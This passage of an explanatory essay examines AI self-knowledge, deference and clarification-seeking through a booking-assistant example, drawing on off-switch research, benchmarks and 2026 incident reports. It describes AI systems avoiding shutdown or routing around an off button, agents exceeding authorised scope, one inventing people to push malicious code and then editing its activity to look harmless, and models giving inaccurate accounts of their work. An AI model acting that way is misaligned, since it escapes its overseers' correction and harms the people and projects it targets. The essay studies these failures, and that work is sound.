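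After ordinary training, the reports were accurate on new text. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running. The reports hardly reflected the change for neurons in later layers, unless the word was at the very end of the text. The model had learned to predict the neuron's value from the text, as someone might guess a thermometer's reading from the snow outside. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass, and they saw it for two other kinds of internal signal. Even a model that passes many tests of accuracy may therefore not be reading its own state.

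Their remedy was to overwrite the value inside the network at random during training and reward the model for reporting the new one. This removed most of the bypass and made reports of unaltered values more accurate on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. The theorem on honest reporting doesn't apply here because it covers training based only on behaviour, and this feedback depends on an internal value.

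But practice on some neurons didn't help with others, or with layers left out of training, so developers would have to know in advance which states they wanted to ask about. They can set a neuron to 3 and know that the right answer is 3, but nobody knows how to be that precise in setting a motive, such as wanting to spare a passenger a change of planes.

### Which reports could a user rely on?

For the booking assistant, the evidence supports some kinds of report much better than others.

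| What the assistant reports | Evidence that the report draws on its internal states |
|---|---|
| It tends to favour quiet hotels | Fairly good for trained habits in some larger models, though smaller ones can get their habits backwards |
| It would buy the next fare up | Some, in simple cases, for models trained to predict themselves |
| It doesn't remember when the airport opened | A weak private signal exists, but a confident false memory may look like a true one |
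| It will probably get a long calculation wrong | None found beyond what another model's states reveal |
| Something unusual is affecting it | Some, but the report is unreliable about what the disturbance is or where it came from |
| It chose the direct flight to spare her a change | None of these experiments tests an everyday explanation like this |

Users most naturally ask for the last kind of report. Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe even the methods they use for calculations. He also warns that when Claude correctly detected an injected concept, it often added unverifiable details about how the experience felt. The woman has a better way to check the assistant's explanation that doesn't rely on introspection. She can make the flight through Madrid €300 cheaper in a new conversation and see what the assistant books.

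## Can knowing its limits make a model follow intentions better?

A booking assistant that knew its own limits could notice, before buying a ticket, that it may have misread the request, and ask the user. Afterwards, it could tell the user where it had departed from their instructions. In both cases, the assistant needs a reason to consult the user as well as an accurate sense of how likely it is to be right.

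### When is it worth asking?

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an AI system has such a reason. In their model, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much it would be worth to a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to decide whether to allow it. Its only goal is to get her as much value as possible.

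If she never makes mistakes, waiting is never worse than acting. She allows the action when it's good for her and stops it when it's bad, so the robot gets the gains and none of the losses. Waiting is strictly better as long as the robot thinks both outcomes are possible, even if it is 99% sure the action is good. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and if she might make a mistake, it has a reason not to wait.

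Real people do make mistakes. Suppose that buying a ticket would be worth either +10 or −10 to the woman, and that she gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. At even odds, buying without asking is worth 0 on average, while asking is worth

0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 3.

| Assistant's confidence that she wants the ticket | Value of buying at once | Value of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
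| 10% | −8 | −1 | Don't buy (0) |
| 50% | 0 | 3 | Ask |
| 70% | 4 | 5 | Ask |
| 90% | 8 | 7 | Buy |

The assistant should ask whenever its confidence is between 20% and 80%. Above 80%, it relies on its own judgement over hers and buys without asking. If it is well calibrated, this benefits her, since buying at 90% gets her 1 more than asking would. But if its confidence is 90% when the odds are really even, it still buys without asking, and she gets 3 less than if it had asked.

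Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise caution designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one won't be much use. In their simulations, the person got the most value when the robot was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted.

Discrimination helps too. Suppose half of the woman's requests are clear enough to justify 90% confidence, and the other half justify only 50%. An overconfident assistant that always buys gets her an average of 4 per request, and one that always asks gets her 5. An assistant that can tell the two kinds apart gets her 5.5 by asking only about the unclear requests. If the time and annoyance of answering a question reduce the value to her by 1, always asking gets her 4 and asking selectively gets her 5.

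Even when an agent is right to be confident, a small chance of human error can remove the reason to defer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which an assistant thinks a hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its client, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a client who never errs is worth 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer doesn't reflect what she wants, because she misspoke or is fooling herself, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

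That may be the right decision if the assistant's starting beliefs are reasonable. Neth worries that designers made the robot uncertain so they wouldn't have to specify exactly what people want, and now have to get its starting beliefs right instead. He also points out that agents that are especially averse to bad outcomes, or that doubt their own ability to learn correctly from evidence, may sometimes prefer not to learn.

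### A model that thinks it has learned enough

The person's decision is the robot's only source of information in the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, a robot might disable its switch, get the information it needs and then decide for itself. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses a stronger form of this objection, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An AI designed to satisfy people's preferences can study people until it has nothing more to learn from them. After that, uncertainty gives it no reason to defer. If it expects to reach that point, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off, so that it can act on its conclusions later.

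Defenders of the approach reply that if the AI has learned people's preferences correctly, its refusal to be switched off is good for those people. The objection applies only if the AI is still wrong after seeing all the evidence, which could happen if its initial assumptions ruled out the truth. Defenders therefore blame the assumptions and don't see deference as a separate problem. I think they're right about the cause, but this isn't very reassuring, since people most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake. Behaviour alone can't identify what people want, so an AI with bad assumptions about how people err could study them forever and still be wrong.

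In an example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 to a person and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot values the −50 outcome at +54. This robot prefers the risky action in either case, so nothing it learns from her order to shut down can change its decision. Across all the robots, the −50 outcome happens 5% of the time, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the robots can gain for her otherwise.

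The faulty robot is right to be uncertain, since the two cases are equally likely, but it is wrong about what is good. Carey shows that hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown order fixes this example, unless the robot can reach the risky outcome by a route that avoids the button. He argues for relying on one small, verified override, because it is much harder to be sure that all of a robot's beliefs and values are correct.

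*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that a robot obeys too little when its model leaves out something people care about, and obeys more when its model includes irrelevant features, so the second mistake is safer. If the woman hates changing planes, an assistant that considers only price and arrival time will be too sure of what she wants. One that also considers whether she cares about the colour of the seats will ask some unnecessary questions, but it's less likely to overrule her.

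#### When each side knows something the other doesn't

An AI may also have a good reason not to defer if it knows something that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

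| User's system | Value of running old code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?" without describing the code, the user's best policy is to agree only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, for an average of 1.75. So under the best policy, the assistant sometimes acts without asking the user, even though the user is perfectly rational.

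But if the assistant can tell her which kind of code it has, she can make the right choice every time, which gives an average of 2. The assistant's question is therefore more useful if it includes what the assistant knows. Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer if it can communicate everything it has observed, but that letting it communicate only a little more sometimes makes it defer less.

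### Do agents ask?

Language models may not behave like these ideal agents. Neth notes that nothing in their architecture obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected value. Researchers have therefore tested whether models ask for clarification when their instructions are incomplete.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on tasks with missing information, in 100 sessions each, and gave them a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its work and Claude's 50%, by which point an assistant changing a booking might already have cancelled the old ticket.

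An agent that asks more often may still ask poorly. *LHAW* (2026) used a language model to judge agents' questions on tasks of this kind. GPT-5.2 asked needless questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything. The Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little, doing so in 31% of the trials in which they asked anything. Across all models, agents asked too little in 26% of trials, and in 48% of the trials where they failed the task. Asking too little may have caused some of those failures, although harder tasks could also have made both more common.

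Models can do much worse when they don't ask for information they need. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), leading models succeeded on 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information they needed, but on only 4–24% when some of it was missing and they had to decide whether to ask. The models were capable of the work, so most of the drop must come from not getting the missing information or not using it.

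#### Missing goals and missing rules

An agent tends to get stuck when it doesn't know what to produce, but it can carry on without noticing a problem when it doesn't know about a restriction. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this difference with 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio. They wrote a complete version of each task and six others in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models, each running in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and context), made 20,160 attempts in total.

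Unclear goals lowered the share of tasks completed by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points, but lowered the share of runs that obeyed the constraints by 73.0 points. When constraints were unclear, the agents mostly finished the work but broke the rules while doing it. Some of those rules weren't in the agents' instructions, so breaking them wasn't always disobedience.

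Huang and colleagues left the agents' questions unanswered and estimated what answers would have achieved. For each run that included a question, they substituted the same system's average result on the complete version of the task. By this estimate, answers would have let the agents finish incomplete work but would not have prevented most of the rule violations. How often agents asked questions varied more between harnesses than between models, so a developer may be able to change it without retraining the model.

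#### Training models to ask

Telling a model to ask when it's unsure doesn't seem to be enough. In experiments by Li, Wu and Meng (*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, 2026), models that had only been prompted to ask either did so for every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The paper's training method therefore uses two rewards, one based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer and the other on whether the query was ambiguous.

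An agent trained with another method, *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions together, it decided correctly whether to ask 83.95% of the time. Since that is lower than its accuracy on vague instructions alone, it must have asked for unnecessary clarification on more than 16% of the clear ones.

Training can also reduce the number of questions a model asks. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model was trained to ask only relevant questions about software tasks that the user could answer. Its questions led to success as often as GPT-5's did (about 37% of the time), but it asked an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The user was simulated, and real users might be less patient or less sure of what they want. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* also reports that reinforcement learning improved both the questions and the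 success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model, including in areas where it hadn't been trained.

These results don't show that the models got better at judging their own uncertainty. A model could learn to recognise the kinds of request that usually lack a detail, such as a flight booking with no return date, without learning to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. The difference may not matter to the user until she makes an unusual request.

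Calibration matters more directly when a model must decide whether to hand over a task. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses a weaker model that can pass its work to a stronger one, and proves a bound on the weaker model's losses that depends on how well calibrated it is about its own success. The evidence comes mainly from simulations. Since real agents tend to overestimate their chances of success, they would hand tasks over too late.

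People can also answer only a limited number of questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that can search for missing information, ask a person for it, or do work that doesn't depend on it. Having other work can make it worthwhile for an agent to ask sooner, since it can work while it waits, and this increases the demand on the person.

An agent can sometimes avoid waiting for an answer by stating an assumption and proceeding. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes this from both asking and failing to notice the gap. Saying "I've assumed you want to arrive by dinner" works well when the agent is listing flights, but not when it has already bought a non-refundable ticket.

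### Owning up afterwards

In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described training models to confess when they had not followed their instructions. A confession can help the user correct an error, though it comes too late to prevent it.

How useful confessions are depends on the share of departures that a model admits and the share of good work that it wrongly confesses to spoiling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant departs from its instructions in 50 of 1,000 bookings, admits 80% of these, and falsely confesses to departures in 2% of the other bookings. The woman's employer gets 59 confessions to check, of which 40 are real. Ten departures remain hidden among the other 941 bookings, or about 1% of them, compared with 5% of the original 1,000.

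The ten that remain are unlikely to be a random sample. The assistant won't have noticed that it did anything wrong in some of them, and better self-knowledge could help with those. It may have noticed its mistake in others and kept quiet. If confessing lowers a model's reward for the task, training will teach it to keep quiet, so developers need to reward confession separately from the task. They also need a way to tell whether a confession is complete. Where they can't check, the theorem on honest reporting applies, so feedback on behaviour can't guarantee that the model will admit what it knows.

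Reports about OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that inaccurate self-reporting was still a problem in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes described its actions inaccurately and that OpenAI found it more deceptive than its predecessor.

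### Did the agents know they were out of bounds?

GPT-6.1 Astra also tended to go beyond what it was authorised to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping early, and that Jain said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within what it is allowed to do.

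An agent might exceed its scope because it doesn't know where the limit is, or because it knows and continues anyway. The press accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra don't establish which happened. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but that the original report didn't name the evaluations. If the model gave an inaccurate account of its work, it could have been hiding something, or it could have lost track of what it did.

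More is public about an incident in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents based on seven models a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse and left the agents connected to the internet so that they could download tools. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by inventing several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused.

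Some of the evidence points to ignorance. According to OpenAI's account, the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several out-of-scope systems, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real, since some may have thought the people were part of the exercise.

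Other evidence is harder to explain that way. Agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. When someone publicly questioned the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This suggests it could predict that people would object, though it might have done the same in a game against simulated defenders.

AISI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model on which GPT-6.1 was based, addressed some of these doubts. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra carried out an unsanctioned software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none in a smaller set of runs for GPT-5.5. In some tests, it attacked even though the instructions prohibited anything not listed as in scope. In its reasoning, it sometimes identified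 an action as out of scope and then justified it anyway, for example because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

This is the best published evidence of disregard, because an agent that writes that an action is out of scope and then takes it has evidently recognised the limit. However, the 29.2% includes every completed attack, whether or not the model had recognised the limit, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its decision. If Astra suspected a simulation, it may also have been right to think that the attack would do no harm, although AISI still counts these cases as failures to follow instructions.

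The tests also ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and they don't measure how often Astra breaks rules in general. OpenAI says that in its own evaluations Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be true, since a model might follow most rules more reliably but break one kind of rule more often when doing so would help with a difficult task.

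Agents can also disregard their doubts outside simulations. During the Hugging Face attack, an agent expressed doubt about exposed credentials. That kind of doubt should lead an agent to ask a question, but the activity continued.

### Errors of ignorance and errors of aim

A model makes an error of ignorance when it lacks a fact that would have prevented the error, such as that the woman has to be in Lisbon for dinner. It makes an error of aim because it is pursuing something other than what she wants. One way to tell them apart is to give the model the missing fact and see whether its behaviour changes.

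The complete tasks in Huang and colleagues' experiment come close to this test. Compliance was 73 points higher when the constraints were clear, so most violations in the unclear versions probably came from not knowing the constraints. GPT-6 Astra attacked even when AISI stated the limits explicitly, so ignorance of the rule could no longer explain the attack.

Better self-knowledge can reduce errors of ignorance in a model that is trying to do what the user wants, because the model can recognize when to ask. It doesn't help if the model has a different aim. Suppose training has given the booking assistant a goal of completing bookings, so that buying the ticket is worth 10 to it whether or not the woman wants it. If there is a 50% chance that she wants the ticket, she would approve half the time, so asking is worth 5. If there is a 90% chance, she would approve 74% of the time, so asking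 is worth 7.4. Even if she certainly wanted it, she would mistakenly refuse one time in five, so asking would be worth 8. However well calibrated the assistant is, buying without asking is always worth more to it.

Many real errors probably involve both poor self-knowledge and too little weight given to rules. For example, an agent may suspect that a rule exists but not check, because its training rewarded finished work more than it penalised broken rules. To avoid the error, the agent has to notice its doubt and give the rule enough weight to act on that doubt. Training that improves only its self-knowledge could therefore leave its behaviour unchanged.

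A payment system that requires the woman's approval protects against both kinds of error, because the assistant can't complete the purchase alone, regardless of its knowledge or goals. This protection fails if the assistant can find another way to pay, just as Carey's robot found a way around the button. It also doesn't stop the woman from approving the wrong flight by mistake.
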